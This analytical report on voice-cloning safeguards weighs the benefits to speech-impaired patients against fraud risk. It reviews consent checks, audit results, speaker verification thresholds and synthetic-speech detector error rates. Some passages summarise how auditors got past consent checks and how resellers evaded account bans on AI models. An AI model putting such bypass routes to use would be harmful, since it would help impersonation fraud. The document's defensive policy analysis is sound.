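These scores assume that a refused misuser gives up. Some will get a clone elsewhere, since other companies and open-weight models offer the same capability. If half of the refused misusers would do the same harm with another tool, then 147 of the 294 misusers the leakier gate admits would have done that harm anyway. Compared with refusal, the gate then adds 180 units of benefit and 147 of harm, for a score of +33.

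Substitution by patients has the opposite effect. If a refused patient can get an equally good voice from Apple or a charity, this provider's service adds nothing for that patient. Let *s* be the share of refused misusers who do the same harm elsewhere and *r* the share of refused legitimate users who get the same benefit elsewhere. The gate then beats refusal when:

*t*/*f* > ((1 − *p*)/*p*) × (*h*(1 − *s*))/(*b*(1 − *r*))

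If the two shares are equal they cancel, and the provider is back where it started.

| Choice | Nobody substitutes | Half of misusers do | Half of both groups do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open access | −780 | −290 | −390 |
| Gate admitting 5% of misusers | +131 | +155.5 | +65.5 |
| Gate admitting 30% of misusers | −114 | +33 | −57 |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Patients' alternatives matter as well as misusers', though people who argue that refusal is pointless usually mention only the misusers'. A fraudster needs a voice that will pass for a minute on a bad phone line, and many tools can produce one. A patient may need one that works in her language, runs on her communication aid and can be made from old recordings. That suggests *s* is higher than *r*, which favours keeping the service open to patients, though the gap may not be large where free alternatives exist.

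Researchers use the term "marginal risk" for the harm a tool adds beyond what people could already do without it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) looked for evidence of marginal risk in a 2019 paper by Ovadya and Whittlestone that discussed voice cloning scams. It found that the 2019 paper identified the threat clearly but made very little direct comparison with closed models or other technologies that could be used for the same scams.

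The closest measurements of substitution come from other markets. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) examines police seizures of "booter" sites, which sell attacks that knock websites offline by flooding them with traffic. In December 2022 police seized 49 web addresses, which took half of the working booters offline. More than half of the seized sites came back, typically within a day, but their new addresses drew 80–90% less traffic. Attacks worldwide fell by 20–40% for about six weeks at most. A second round of seizures in May 2023 had little visible effect. If voice cloning behaves similarly, refusal may prevent a good deal of harm in the first weeks and much less after that.

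*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tracks three other forums after MrDeepfakes, a large site for fake sexual images of real people, closed in May 2025. The closure came within a week of the US House of Representatives passing a bill against such images. On all three forums, activity involving these images stayed at or above the level predicted from trends in other kinds of pornography there. However, the rise on one forum began before either event, and the study does not show whether the increases made up for everything MrDeepfakes had hosted.

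When a site bans a tool, the tool can move to another site, and so can its users. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) reports 33,804 add-on models for copying real people's likenesses on CivitAI, a site for sharing image models. After CivitAI banned them, about 5,000 such models reportedly reappeared on Hugging Face, another model-sharing site.

Offline crime moves elsewhere less readily than online crime. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing cites a 2008 review by Guerette and Bowers of projects that made particular crimes harder to commit. Where evaluators looked for crime moving elsewhere, they found it in 26% of cases, and they found benefits spreading beyond the project in 27%. When crime did move, it usually cancelled only part of the gain. The online cases are probably the better guide to voice cloning, though, because a fraudster can open another website more easily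 than a burglar can find another street.

Substitution also creates a problem when companies reason about it separately. Suppose two companies offer open access, and anyone refused by one would simply go to the other. Each can correctly conclude that its own gate would prevent nothing, so neither builds one, even if two gates together would stop most misusers. AI companies have put this reasoning into their safety policies for much more dangerous capabilities. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found "marginal risk" clauses in the policies of OpenAI and Anthropic. Under Anthropic's policy, if a competitor developed a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". The review criticises such clauses for tying a company's standards to what its competitors do, whatever the absolute level of risk.

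### Why pass rates change

Misusers can try again after being refused, so a provider that tests its gate, finds that 5% of misusers get through, and puts that figure into the formula might understate the risk. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, someone who tries four times has an 18.5% chance of getting in. In the worked example, that alone is enough to make refusal the better choice. If refused patients also tried again, refusal would become the better choice at five attempts per misuser instead of four.

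Misusers can try again cheaply if the gate depends on something they can buy. Many websites ask new users for a code sent by text message, partly to check that a real person is opening the account. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) tracked what underground sellers charge to get past this check. The average price over a year was $0.10 in the UK and $0.26 in the US, but $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards cost more and buyers face photo ID rules. When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large seller and over 90% with another. The pass rate for the same gate can therefore vary widely depending on which seller a misuser chooses.

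One admitted account can also serve many people. If each of the 49 misusers who pass the better gate sells access and so causes as much harm as four misusers, the score falls from +131 to −16. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) describes resellers who gave AI developers in China access to Anthropic's models, which the company does not sell there. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, mixed the developers' requests with those of unrelated customers, and replaced accounts as Anthropic banned them. Resale also helps people attack computer systems. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the UK's National Cyber Security Centre as attributing attackers' lower costs partly to "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

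Anthropic also said that fraudulent accounts most often came through its programmes for education, security research and startups, so it tightened verification there. This suggests that an easy route for any deserving group could also attract fraud. A special route for patients would work well at first, when few misusers knew about it, so its early pass rate would be a poor guide to the later one. Anderljung and Hazell recommend keeping the details of such checks private for this reason, but an honest patient also needs to know what evidence to bring.

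Even an unchanged average pass rate can mislead, because some misusers would do far more harm than others. Suppose one of the 980 misusers is a professional who would do 1,000 units of harm, while the rest would do one unit each. The professional has the most reason to beat the gate. If he is certain to get through and each of the others still has a 5% chance, the score is about −869. A provider that reports stopping 95% of misusers may still have let through the most harmful ones.

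Gates change the behaviour of legitimate users too. Deshpande and Li (2019), in *Who Is Screened Out?*, studied the closing of American government offices that helped people apply for disability benefits. In the surrounding areas, applications fell by 10% but the number of people receiving benefits fell by 16%. The closings disproportionately deterred eligible people, especially those with little education. Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982) had argued that a tedious application improves targeting because people who can earn a lot in the time it takes won't bother. In a mathematical appendix, Deshpande and Li show that this reverses if the application is harder for the people who need help most.

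Someone losing their speech, and perhaps the use of their hands, will struggle to make phone calls or fill in forms. If the gate deters half of the patients from applying and admits 90% of those who do apply, the true value of *t* is 0.45, and the better gate's score drops to +41. The provider's records would still show a 90% admission rate because they omit people who never applied.

### Making the test harder for misusers

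In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) considers how an employer can use education to tell productive applicants from unproductive ones when all of them have a reason to claim to be productive. He shows that education works as a signal only if getting it is less of a burden for productive people, counting time and mental strain as well as money. If the burden is the same for everyone, everyone makes the same decision about education and the employer learns nothing from it.

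In his example, one group of workers is worth 1 to the employer and the other is worth 2. Reaching a level of education *y* costs the first group *y* and the second only *y*/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone who reaches a required level *y\** and 1 to everyone else. The less productive workers skip the education if 2 − *y\** is less than 1, and the more productive ones get it if 2 − *y\**/2 is greater than 1. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups.

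A ticked box fails this test because ticking it is equally easy for a patient and a fraudster. A fee can be worse than useless. If a clone is worth $500 to a patient and $5,000 to a fraudster who expects one successful theft, a $600 fee would drive away the patient and keep the fraudster. In Spence's example both groups compete for the same wage, but a misuser may gain more from a clone than a patient does, so the difference in burden has to be larger to make up for it.

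Reading a consent statement aloud is a much better signal. A patient who can still speak can do it in a few seconds, while someone cloning a stranger has to trick the stranger into reading it or forge the recording. A patient who has already lost her speech cannot do it, but a letter from a speech therapist might work for her, since it is easy to get for someone already in treatment and hard for anyone else. No single signal is easy for every legitimate user to provide, which is a reason to accept several, but each additional route gives misusers another one to attack.

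Spence distinguishes signals, which people can acquire, from indices, which they cannot change. Having motor neurone disease is close to an index, since nobody can acquire the disease to get access to voice cloning. The paperwork used to prove a diagnosis is a signal, and its value depends on how hard it is to forge.

In Spence's model, raising the education requirement *y\** from 1.1 to 1.9 gives the employer no new information, because 1.1 already separates the two groups. But it cuts what productive workers have left after education costs from 1.45 to 1.05. Likewise, a cautious provider that tightens a requirement already strict enough to deter misusers only burdens patients.

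### Objections to adding up benefits and harms

One objection is that nobody should balance a patient's gain against a wrong done to somebody else. On this view, a stranger has a right not to have his voice copied by a fraudster, and the service's help to 18 patients does not justify violating that right. The copying is wrong even if nobody loses money. For example, Sharma and colleagues list copying voices from actors' audition recordings among the risks.

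A defender of the calculation could increase *h* for every unauthorised clone. This would count harms that the fraud statistics miss, but it would still weigh the right against benefits, which the objector rejects. A provider could instead treat each violation as infinitely bad, but then it would have to refuse everyone, because no screening process keeps out every misuser. Few people apply that standard to cameras or telephones, which people also misuse against others without their consent.

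A more plausible version distinguishes violating someone's right from failing to stop someone else from violating it. A company that clones an actor's voice without permission for its own product violates the actor's right, and no amount of benefit to others excuses that. A company that sells cloning to the public risks failing to stop its customers from violating speakers' rights, and owes those speakers reasonable precautions. If 60% of applicants were legitimate, open access would come out ahead of the better gate in the worked example, because turning away one patient in ten would do more harm than the gate prevented. A provider that owed speakers precautions would still use the gate.

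The opposing objection comes from disability rights. One could argue that patients' access to their own voices should not depend on how many fraudsters apply, just as a building's owner cannot leave out a wheelchair ramp because burglars might use it. The comparison is imperfect because a patient without a clone still has a stock voice, whereas someone without a ramp may not get in at all. Fraud victims also have claims, and some of them are disabled too. It is also unclear whether the duty would fall on every company with a cloning model or on health services and governments, which could pay for safe access.

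But the objection does show a problem with treating *c* like any other cost. Suppose the better gate needs human reviewers who cost 0.2 units per applicant. The score is then −69, so under the formula the provider should refuse everyone, even though patients gain far more from the gate than misusers take. The reviewers' pay is the only reason not to serve them. Someone who thinks patients have a right to their voices would say that the provider, or a public body, should pay it. The speaker's right and the patient's right conflict only to the extent that the gate fails to tell patients from misusers, so both rights are reasons to spend more on telling them apart.

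A more practical complaint is that nobody knows *h* or *b*, because neither patient studies nor fraud statistics measure them. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), which proposes giving defenders of computer systems more access to AI than other people get, acknowledges that levels of access are difficult to justify or calibrate without rigorous threat models. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) calls its own calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but argues that an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none. It also warns against always assuming the worst to account for uncertainty, because this burdens companies unnecessarily.

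*Decision curve analysis revisited* notes that in medicine, the weight given to treating a healthy person, relative to missing an ill one, is typically subjective and varies between doctors and between patients. Analysts therefore plot a test's net benefit over a range of weights to see where the recommendation changes.

A voice provider can do the same. With 2% legitimate applicants and no substitution, the better gate beats refusal if serving a patient does more than 2.7 times as much good as serving a misuser does harm. The leakier gate requires a ratio above 16.3. People who disagree about whether a patient's voice is worth five misuses or fifteen can still agree to use the better gate and reject the leakier one. If some of them think it is worth only two, or as many as thirty, their disagreement affects the decision, and better estimates of the pass rates will not resolve it.

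## Asking for consent: tick-boxes and recorded statements

Most voice cloning services ask about consent with either a tick-box or a set sentence that the speaker reads aloud. Almost anyone can tick the box and gain access, including fraudsters. Testers have often bypassed the spoken check too, and people who have lost their speech cannot read the sentence aloud.

### Self-attestation

A service that relies on self-attestation takes the user's word. In July 2026 the Consumer Federation of America asked the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general to investigate Speechify for this practice. The group's *Draft Complaint* (2026) describes a checkbox and a name field on Speechify Studio, the company's product for creators. Users could enter any name, and a different one for each voice. The testers cloned the voice of a private person and then Joe Biden's, and had the Biden clone repeat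 the message of the 2024 New Hampshire robocall.

A tick-box cannot stop someone who is prepared to lie, but people who had not thought about consent learn from it that they need permission, and it gives the company grounds to close an account later. It also shifts responsibility to the user. ConductAtlas, which analyses companies' terms, concluded in 2026 that ElevenLabs' policy leaves obtaining consent entirely to the user and does not specify how the company would confirm it.

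In *Alania-2*, Saygili, Kaplaner and colleagues (2026) describe a Turkish speech system that their company, PatientDesk AI, sells to other businesses. A customer can make an instant clone from 3 to 30 seconds of audio after declaring that the speaker consents, and the company stores the declaration with the voice. They are unusually frank about the weakness of this check, writing that "only the user's statement of consent stands in the way of misuse". For a professional clone, the speaker must also read a randomly chosen sentence aloud in the browser within 15 minutes.

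PatientDesk AI therefore applies its stronger check to professional clones, which sound more like the original speaker than instant clones do. In one test of likeness, where 1 would be a perfect match, professional clones averaged 0.77 and instant clones 0.66. The difference matters to a narrator, but probably much less to a fraudster who only has to sound right for a minute on the phone. The company plans to add live verification to instant clones too.

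### What speakers have to read

OpenAI supplies a fixed consent statement in each of 16 languages. In English, the speaker says they own the voice and adds, "I consent to OpenAI using this voice to create a synthetic voice model". The upload fails if the speaker doesn't follow the script, and OpenAI rejects the clone if the separate voice sample comes from someone else.

Microsoft's sentence has two blanks, which the speaker fills with their own name and the name of the company that will use the recordings "to create and use a synthetic version of my voice". The customer types in both names, which must match the recording. The speaker learns more from this sentence than from OpenAI's, which names OpenAI but not the business that will decide what the clone says. However, the speaker only declares that they are "aware" of the plan, rather than consenting to it as in OpenAI's version.

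xAI asks for a passphrase instead. According to xAI's *Custom Voices*, the announcement of the service, the speaker reads the phrase aloud in the company's console. Software transcribes it on the spot and then compares the voice with a longer recording. The announcement said that nobody could clone a voice from a pre-existing recording. A later product page, xAI's *Clone your voice from 2 minutes of audio*, keeps both checks but lets the user upload the longer recording.

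The passphrase on that page is six unrelated words, beginning "lantern river copper". xAI says that reading a passphrase verifies consent as well as presence, but a person who reads out six random words has not agreed to anything. Someone tricked into reading them would get no hint of what the recording is for, whereas OpenAI's and Microsoft's sentences at least mention a synthetic voice.

xAI's larger customers have another route. xAI's *Custom Voices* guide for developers lets companies on an Enterprise plan create a voice by sending an audio file straight to its servers. The file is the only thing they must supply, and the form has no field for a consent recording. Their contracts with xAI may deal with consent, but the speaker does not have to say anything.

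Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, built the demonstration described in *Voice Cloning with Consent* (2025) to combine the benefits of both approaches. A language model writes two new sentences for each speaker. In one, the speaker consents to the use of a named cloning model. The other is about something ordinary, such as the weather or coffee, and gives the software a wider range of sounds to copy. The new wording ties the recording to one occasion, and the consent sentence makes clear to the speaker what they are agreeing to. Hugging Face recommends recording directly from a microphone and acknowledges that the method is not foolproof.

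### Two audits

In May 2024 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested six popular cloning tools. Its researchers took about two minutes of public audio from each of eight politicians and tried to make each tool produce five false statements in each voice, such as an admission of election fraud, for a total of 240 tests. They counted a test as a safety failure if the politician was recognisable and at least two researchers agreed that the clip could mislead people. The tools failed 193 tests, or 80%.

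| Tool | Required a recorded statement | Convincing clips | Unconvincing clips | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invideo AI | Yes | 38 | 2 | 0 |
| Descript | Yes | 34 | 6 | 0 |
| Veed | Yes | 27 | 13 | 0 |
| Speechify | No | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| PlayHT | No | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| ElevenLabs | No | 14 | 1 | 25 |

The tools that required a recorded statement produced convincing clips in 99 of 120 tests, slightly more than the 94 of 120 from the tools that did not. The difference is due to ElevenLabs, which did not require a statement but blocked the voices of the five British and American politicians. Speechify and PlayHT, which had neither safeguard, produced convincing clips in every test.

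The statement requirement did not block any clips. The researchers found a way around it on all three tools, and in the 21 tests those tools passed, the clip was made but sounded wrong. The workaround may have reduced the clips' quality, in which case the requirement made the clones worse without preventing them.

The 240 tests are also not fully independent. Once a tool has cloned a politician's voice, making it say a second sentence is hardly a new test. ElevenLabs' 25 blocked clips, for example, come from five blocked voices. The audit is better treated as 48 attempts, one for each politician on each tool.

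Consumer Reports, a nonprofit that tests products, published a smaller study in March 2025. Its staff tried to clone a colleague's voice from public audio on six products. In his testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Brookman (2025) reports that they easily succeeded on four: ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo. These four had no technical check on consent, and users only had to tick a box or do something similar.

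Descript and Resemble AI required more than a ticked box. IT Brew reported that Descript made the user record a consent statement, while Resemble AI required live audio for a customer's first clone. Consumer Reports noted that Descript's check would be easy to bypass. Its testers got around Resemble AI's check, but the clone they made was not a compelling imitation.

Consumer Reports picked the six companies to show a range of practices, so the fact that four relied on ticked boxes can't be used to estimate how much of the market did. Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning* adds that the study relied partly on companies' own reports, and that some companies didn't reply.

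Both audits measured what happens when capable people try to defeat a safeguard. Neither measured how many less determined misusers give up when a service asks for a recording, which could be a large share, or how many legitimate users the checks turned away. For the earlier calculation, the audits therefore give a rough upper figure for the pass rate of misusers but no figure for the pass rate of patients.

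### What companies have changed since

Speechify has made the clearest change. Developers who build on its service used to send the speaker's name and email address as evidence of consent. *Migrating to verified voice-cloning consent* describes the new procedure, in which Speechify issues a single-use phrase that soon expires, the speaker reads it aloud, and Speechify checks the words and the voice. Speechify switched off the old method for every customer on September 23, 2026. It normally gives a year's notice, but it shortened the period because "cloning a voice without checking the speaker agreed is a safety liability".

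The new procedure came eight weeks after the complaint to the regulators, though the complaint may not have prompted it. It covers the interface for developers, whereas the Consumer Federation of America tested Speechify Studio. Users of Studio already had to read a script, but the software accepted recordings that did not match it. The new procedure does not affect existing clones, so a voice cloned without permission in August still works unless the company has removed it for another reason.

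In response to the Consumer Reports study, ElevenLabs pointed to its existing safeguards, which the trade news site Biometric Update listed as customer screening, a voice CAPTCHA and a blocklist of public figures. For instant clones, it is unclear whether ElevenLabs checks anything beyond the user's declaration.

### What a recorded sentence proves

At best, a consent recording shows that a particular person said a particular sentence. The consent statements used by OpenAI and Microsoft don't include what the voice will be used for, so an actor who agrees to voice a company's phone menu records the same words as one who agrees to advertise a casino.

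The consent statements also have no end date. OpenAI lets a customer use one consent recording for several voices if the same actor makes several attempts. This is convenient when the first clone sounds bad, but the recording would be equally good evidence of consent in five years, when the actor might have forgotten making it.

Pressure is harder still to detect. An employee may read the sentence because her manager asked her to, and an elderly father may read it because his son told him it was for the bank. Software would find nothing wrong with either recording. Microsoft's wording at least includes the name of the company that will use the voice, but the employee may already know that and feel unable to refuse.

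A provider could make the consent sentence more specific. Hugging Face recommends wording that fits the circumstances, so a speaker who is agreeing to unlimited future use would say so. A narrator might consent only to corrections to one audiobook until the end of 2027. The provider could enforce the date by switching off the voice, but it would struggle to enforce the purpose, because the same words can appear in a corrected line of a novel and in a scam call. xAI lets customers label a voice with a purpose such as narration or advertisement, but the label does not restrict what the voice can be used to say.

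### Withdrawal, death and children

How easily speakers can withdraw a cloned voice if they change their minds depends on who controls the account. According to xAI's guide, the customer's team can delete a voice, and any software that tries to use it afterwards gets an error. That works well for people who cloned their own voices, but a voice actor whose former client holds the account has to ask the client to delete the voice or persuade xAI to step in.

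Speechify's new procedure provides much better evidence that the speaker agreed, but makes it harder for the speaker to withdraw consent. The old form asked for the speaker's email address. Nobody checked it, but a company that did could have written to tell the speaker about the clone and explain how to remove it. The new form doesn't ask for the address, so it gives Speechify no contact details for a speaker who isn't the customer.

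Deleting a cloned voice also doesn't remove the audio already made with it. An actor who withdraws halfway through a series of audiobooks can stop the provider from generating the next one, but the finished ones are already on sale. Publishers would be reluctant to pay for a voice that might be withdrawn at any time, so a contract usually has to settle how much notice the actor must give and what happens to finished work.

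Someone who has died cannot read a consent statement aloud or withdraw consent. The Center for Countering Digital Hate mentions an Indian election candidate who appeared to be endorsed by a former party leader, speaking in a cloned voice after his death. A live check would have prevented that clone. It would also stop a widow from having a clone of her late husband's voice read to their grandchildren, unless he had made the clone himself. It is hard to say whether he would have wanted it. When patients bank their voices, providers could add a line to the form asking whether they would want their voice used after their death.

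Children can often read a consent sentence well enough for the software to accept it, but they usually can't enter into the agreement behind it, so a parent has to decide for them. OpenAI does not let customers design children's voices from a description. A similar ban on cloning from recordings would protect children whose voices strangers take from family videos, but it would also prevent a twelve-year-old from cloning her voice before surgery on her tongue. If a provider accepts children, it would make sense to ask them for consent again once they are adults.

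### Dubbing contracts

Film and television companies usually get consent through a contract. For an agreed fee, an actor may let the studio clone his voice for the Spanish and Hindi versions of one film. The contract specifies the purpose, the languages and often the duration, which the recorded sentences leave out. But the company that makes the clone is not normally a party to the contract and may never see it. It receives a clip of the actor's performance and the customer's assurance that the actor has signed, so it is again relying on self-attestation.

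Contracts can also be too broad, like those some voice actors signed before the current technology existed. California's AB 2602, in force since January 2025, addresses part of this problem. It makes a clause about a digital replica unenforceable if the replica does work the performer would otherwise have done in person, the clause lacks a reasonably specific description of the uses, and neither a lawyer nor a union represented the performer.

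A recorded statement would help these actors even though it contains so little detail. A company with an old contract and a hard drive full of recordings would have to ask the actor to record a new sentence. The actor would then learn of the plan and could refuse or ask for more money. A recorded statement would also have helped the game actor who found that a studio had cloned her voice for small corrections.

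The extra work is trivial for a feature film with a few stars, but harder for a documentary with 60 interviewees or an old film where half the cast has died. A sensible provider might accept contracts for such projects from studios it knows and require recordings from everyone else.

### People who cannot read the sentence

People who have already lost their speech cannot record a consent statement. Sarah Ezekiel, whose clone was made from eight seconds of old audio, could not have read aloud the sentences OpenAI and Microsoft require or xAI's passphrase. None of the three companies' instructions includes an alternative for someone in her position.

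The companies seem to be aware of such people. xAI's announcement lists "individuals who have lost the ability to speak" among its service's intended users, but the procedure it describes requires them to speak. Hugging Face also mentions them as a reason to value voice cloning, but its demonstration begins by asking for two spoken sentences.

Many people who can still talk may fail too. OpenAI rejects any departure from the script, and speech recognition software makes more mistakes with slurred speech. A patient's voice may also have changed so much that it no longer matches his earlier recordings. Some deaf users have accents that the software handles badly. People with dyslexia, for whom Speechify started as a reading aid, may stumble over an unfamiliar phrase that they have to read exactly. OpenAI's list of languages also leaves out Kannada and Tamil, two of the languages that the cancer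 patients in Bengaluru used.

People who can't record a consent statement are often the ones who would benefit most from voice cloning. A patient who can't speak has only old recordings and needs a service that accepts them. Being refused matters less to a patient who can still read a sentence aloud, because he can probably also record the phrases that a traditional voice banking service asks for.

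Using the average benefit per patient hides this. In the worked example, 1,000 people apply, 20 of them patients, and a gate lets in 49 misusers who do 49 units of harm in total. Suppose the ten patients who can no longer speak would gain 15 units each and the ten who can speak would gain five each, so the average is still 10. If the gate admits nine of the patients who can speak and none of the others, multiplying nine by the average benefit and subtracting the harm gives a score of +41. The nine actually gain only 45 units, so the true score is −4, and the provider would do slightly better to refuse everyone.

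Improving the check tends to make the exclusion worse, because the features that make a recording better evidence of present consent also stop a patient from preparing it in advance. With a fixed sentence, a newly diagnosed patient could record his consent while his speech is good and keep it with his banked voice. Microsoft accepts a consent statement that the speaker recorded earlier, so this might work there if he knew which company to name. It can't work with a phrase that expires in 15 minutes, or with one that names a cloning model nobody has built yet.

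Self-attestation has faults, but it lets these patients use voice cloning. Consumer Reports recommended that every company confirm the speaker's consent, for instance by having them read a unique script. Brookman's testimony gives audio editing, film dubbing and narration as examples of legitimate cloning, and people in those trades can generally read a script. But if every provider followed the advice without exceptions, patients with only old recordings could use only open-weight models, which many of them would need help to run. Speechify's change has already removed one option for these patients.

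Most patients who have lost their speech can still consent by typing, signing a form or selecting words with their eyes. But they can't show that the voice in an old recording is theirs. A family video of the patient talking could help, because a member of staff could compare the face in it with the patient's on a video call. A charity or speech therapist could also vouch for them.

Such a route would take staff time, but there are few patients. About 1,200 people in England develop motor neurone disease each year. If all of them asked for an exception and each case took an hour, the work would not fill one full-time job. At the same rate, the roughly 130,000 new patients worldwide each year would need about 75 staff across all the companies that sell voice cloning. Fraudsters posing as patients would add to the workload, by an amount that would depend on how convincing their false cases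 were.

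## Checking that the consenting voice is the cloned voice

A recorded consent statement protects the speaker only if the person who reads it is the person whose voice the customer uploads. OpenAI, Google, xAI and Speechify therefore use speaker verification software to judge whether the consent statement and the uploaded sample come from the same person. It works well for healthy people speaking in their ordinary voices, but less well for actors and for patients who want back the voice they had before they fell ill.

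### From two recordings to a score

The software first uses a neural network to turn each recording into a vector, a list of numbers that describes the voice. The network has learned from many speakers to give similar vectors to recordings of the same person, whatever the person says. ECAPA-TDNN, a widely used network, reduces every recording to 192 numbers.

The software then compares the directions of the two vectors. Kamel, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *InterBias-SV*, a study of speaker verification under difficult conditions, use the standard measure, cosine similarity:

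cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The top line multiplies each number in one vector by its counterpart in the other and adds up the results. Dividing by the lengths of the vectors makes the score depend only on their directions. Suppose each vector had two numbers instead of 192. A consent recording at (3, 4) and an uploaded sample at (4, 3) would score 24/25, or 0.96, close to the maximum of 1. A sample at (4, −3) would score 0. The software accepts the match if the score reaches a threshold the provider has chosen.

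### Choosing the threshold

Two recordings of one person never match exactly, because the microphone, the room and the speaker's mood all affect the sound. Some strangers also sound alike. Wherever the provider sets the threshold for a match, the software may reject a genuine speaker (a false rejection), which lowers the pass rate of legitimate users, or accept somebody else (a false acceptance), which raises the pass rate of misusers.

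Suppose a provider tests its software on ten pairs of recordings from the same person and ten pairs from different people, with these invented scores:

- Same person: 0.87, 0.83, 0.79, 0.76, 0.71, 0.67, 0.63, 0.58, 0.51, 0.43
- Different people: 0.57, 0.49, 0.41, 0.36, 0.32, 0.27, 0.23, 0.17, 0.13, 0.08

| Threshold | False rejections | False acceptances |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
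| 0.50 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| 0.60 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The two error rates are equal at a threshold of 0.50, so this software has an equal error rate (EER) of 10%. Researchers use the EER to compare systems without deciding which error is worse, but a provider has to decide. A provider that cared mainly about stopping impostors might choose 0.60 and turn away three in ten genuine speakers. Kamel and colleagues warn that the EER does not directly measure the risk at the fixed threshold a product uses.

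Saygili and colleagues report that, at a threshold of 0.45, the check PatientDesk AI runs before making a professional clone rejected 0.5% of genuine readings and accepted 0.45% of readings by the wrong person. The false acceptance rate comes from 2,460 pairs of recordings, so it represents about 11 mistakes. The false rejection rate comes from only 84 pairs, where a single mistake would be 1.2%, so 0.5% cannot be the share of those pairs that the check rejected. Even with no mistakes in 84 pairs, the true rate could plausibly be 3% or 4%. All the pairs came from the same 13 people, which adds to the uncertainty.

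ElevenLabs' *Safety* page acknowledges that its safeguards may mistakenly block good actors, but does not say how often.

### Checking that a person is speaking now

A high score shows that the voices in two recordings are similar, but either recording could be machine-generated. *A Geometry-Limited Identification Floor and Its Consequences for Voice-Clone Attribution* (Kato, 2026) tested clones of Japanese voice actors using a threshold set on real speech. ECAPA-TDNN, trained mainly on English, matched 68% of the clones from one conversion tool to the right actor. A version trained on Japanese voice actors matched 82%. Software that recognises a voice better can therefore also be more likely to accept a good copy of it.

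A provider can rule out old recordings by asking the speaker to read a sentence they could not have known in advance. PatientDesk AI draws the sentences for its 15-minute check from about three million combinations. Speech recognition software checks the words, and speaker verification then checks the voice. In one live test, a reading by the wrong person scored 0.20, and the system rejected it within three seconds.

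Asking someone to read an unpredictable sentence does not rule out synthetic speech, because a cloning model can generate any sentence. PatientDesk AI blocks its service from generating a sentence that it is currently asking somebody to read, but it cannot control other people's software, so it would need a detector to recognise synthetic speech made elsewhere.

### How well detectors recognise synthetic speech

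A detector scores each recording for how likely it is to be synthetic and rejects those that score above a threshold. It can err by rejecting real speech or accepting synthetic speech. In *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection*, King (2026) calls detection "anti-spoofing" when it protects an automated system and "deepfake detection" when it protects a human listener, though the technology is essentially the same.

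*Teffic-Audio* (Amphion Team, 2026) reports an equal error rate (EER) of 1.454% across 14 public test sets, the lowest of any public system on that leaderboard. However, the detector's training data included the official training portions of some of those benchmarks. The test recordings were different, and many used other generation methods, but the detector was still trained on related material.

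*VoxENES 2026* (Sharma and Wang, 2026) tested eight existing detectors, without further training, on English and Spanish speech from ten recent generators. The best had an equal error rate (EER) of 28.98%. At the threshold where its two error rates are equal, it would reject about 29 of every 100 genuine speakers and accept about 29 of every 100 synthetic readings. Four detectors had an EER of 47% or more, close to the 50% that guessing would give. On the hardest generator, no detector had an EER below 41%.

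Sharma and Wang did not test Teffic-Audio, so the difference between 1.5% and 29% doesn't show how much worse one detector does on new generators. They compressed, sped up or added noise to most of the synthetic clips but none of the real ones. The best detector's EER ranged from 17% to 48% depending on the treatment, and some of that variation may reflect the treatment itself rather than signs of synthesis. On untreated clips, the best detector still had an EER of 26.7%.

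For a more direct comparison, Kato trained simple classifiers to distinguish real speech from clones. They were right 80–93% of the time on generators they had been trained on, but only 53–71% on two they had not. Purpose-built detectors would probably do better than these on familiar generators, but King also identifies unfamiliar generators as a fundamental problem for detection. A provider can train a detector on the output of its own model and its competitors' current ones, but not on the output of a model that comes out next month.

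A consent check is one of the easier places to use a detector. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) criticises detection research for relying on neutral, read speech and on having the complete recording before analysis begins. These conditions are unrealistic for a phone call, but a consent check meets both. The provider can also ask for a better recording, which the target of a scam call cannot do.

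Every extra check locks out some legitimate users. Suppose a genuine speaker has a 98% chance of passing the word check, 97% of passing the voice match and 95% of passing the detector. If the errors are independent, the chance of passing all three is about 90%. A second attempt helps someone who failed because of temporary background noise, but does little for someone whose voice always scores low.

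### Voice actors and the error floor

Kato's main experiment tested how reliably software can tell 1,168 Japanese voice actors apart. The software received a clip of three or four seconds and picked the actor with the most similar voice. In tests on groups of 497 actors, the best combination of models named the wrong person 2.6% of the time. The error rate rose to 13.0% when the matching clips had to come from different recordings, as they normally would in practice.

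Changing the threshold cannot correct these mistakes, because the software measures the wrong actor's voice as the closest match. Kato also tried several ways of rescoring the candidates, which reduced the errors. He argues that rescoring cannot remove the rest, because they result from how the networks arrange voices. Trained voices are crowded together, and each actor performs in many styles, which seems to matter more. The actors were about 23 times harder to tell apart than professional speakers reading neutrally, but only 2.6 times harder once those speakers also whispered and spoke in falsetto.

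Calling this result a floor may overstate it, because it applies only to the eight networks and the scoring methods that Kato tested. The choice of network made a large difference. ECAPA-TDNN misidentified 9.0% of clips, while the version trained on Japanese voice actors misidentified 1.4%. Across different recordings, though, the specialised version was wrong 13.9% of the time. Kato leaves open whether further training could lower the floor.

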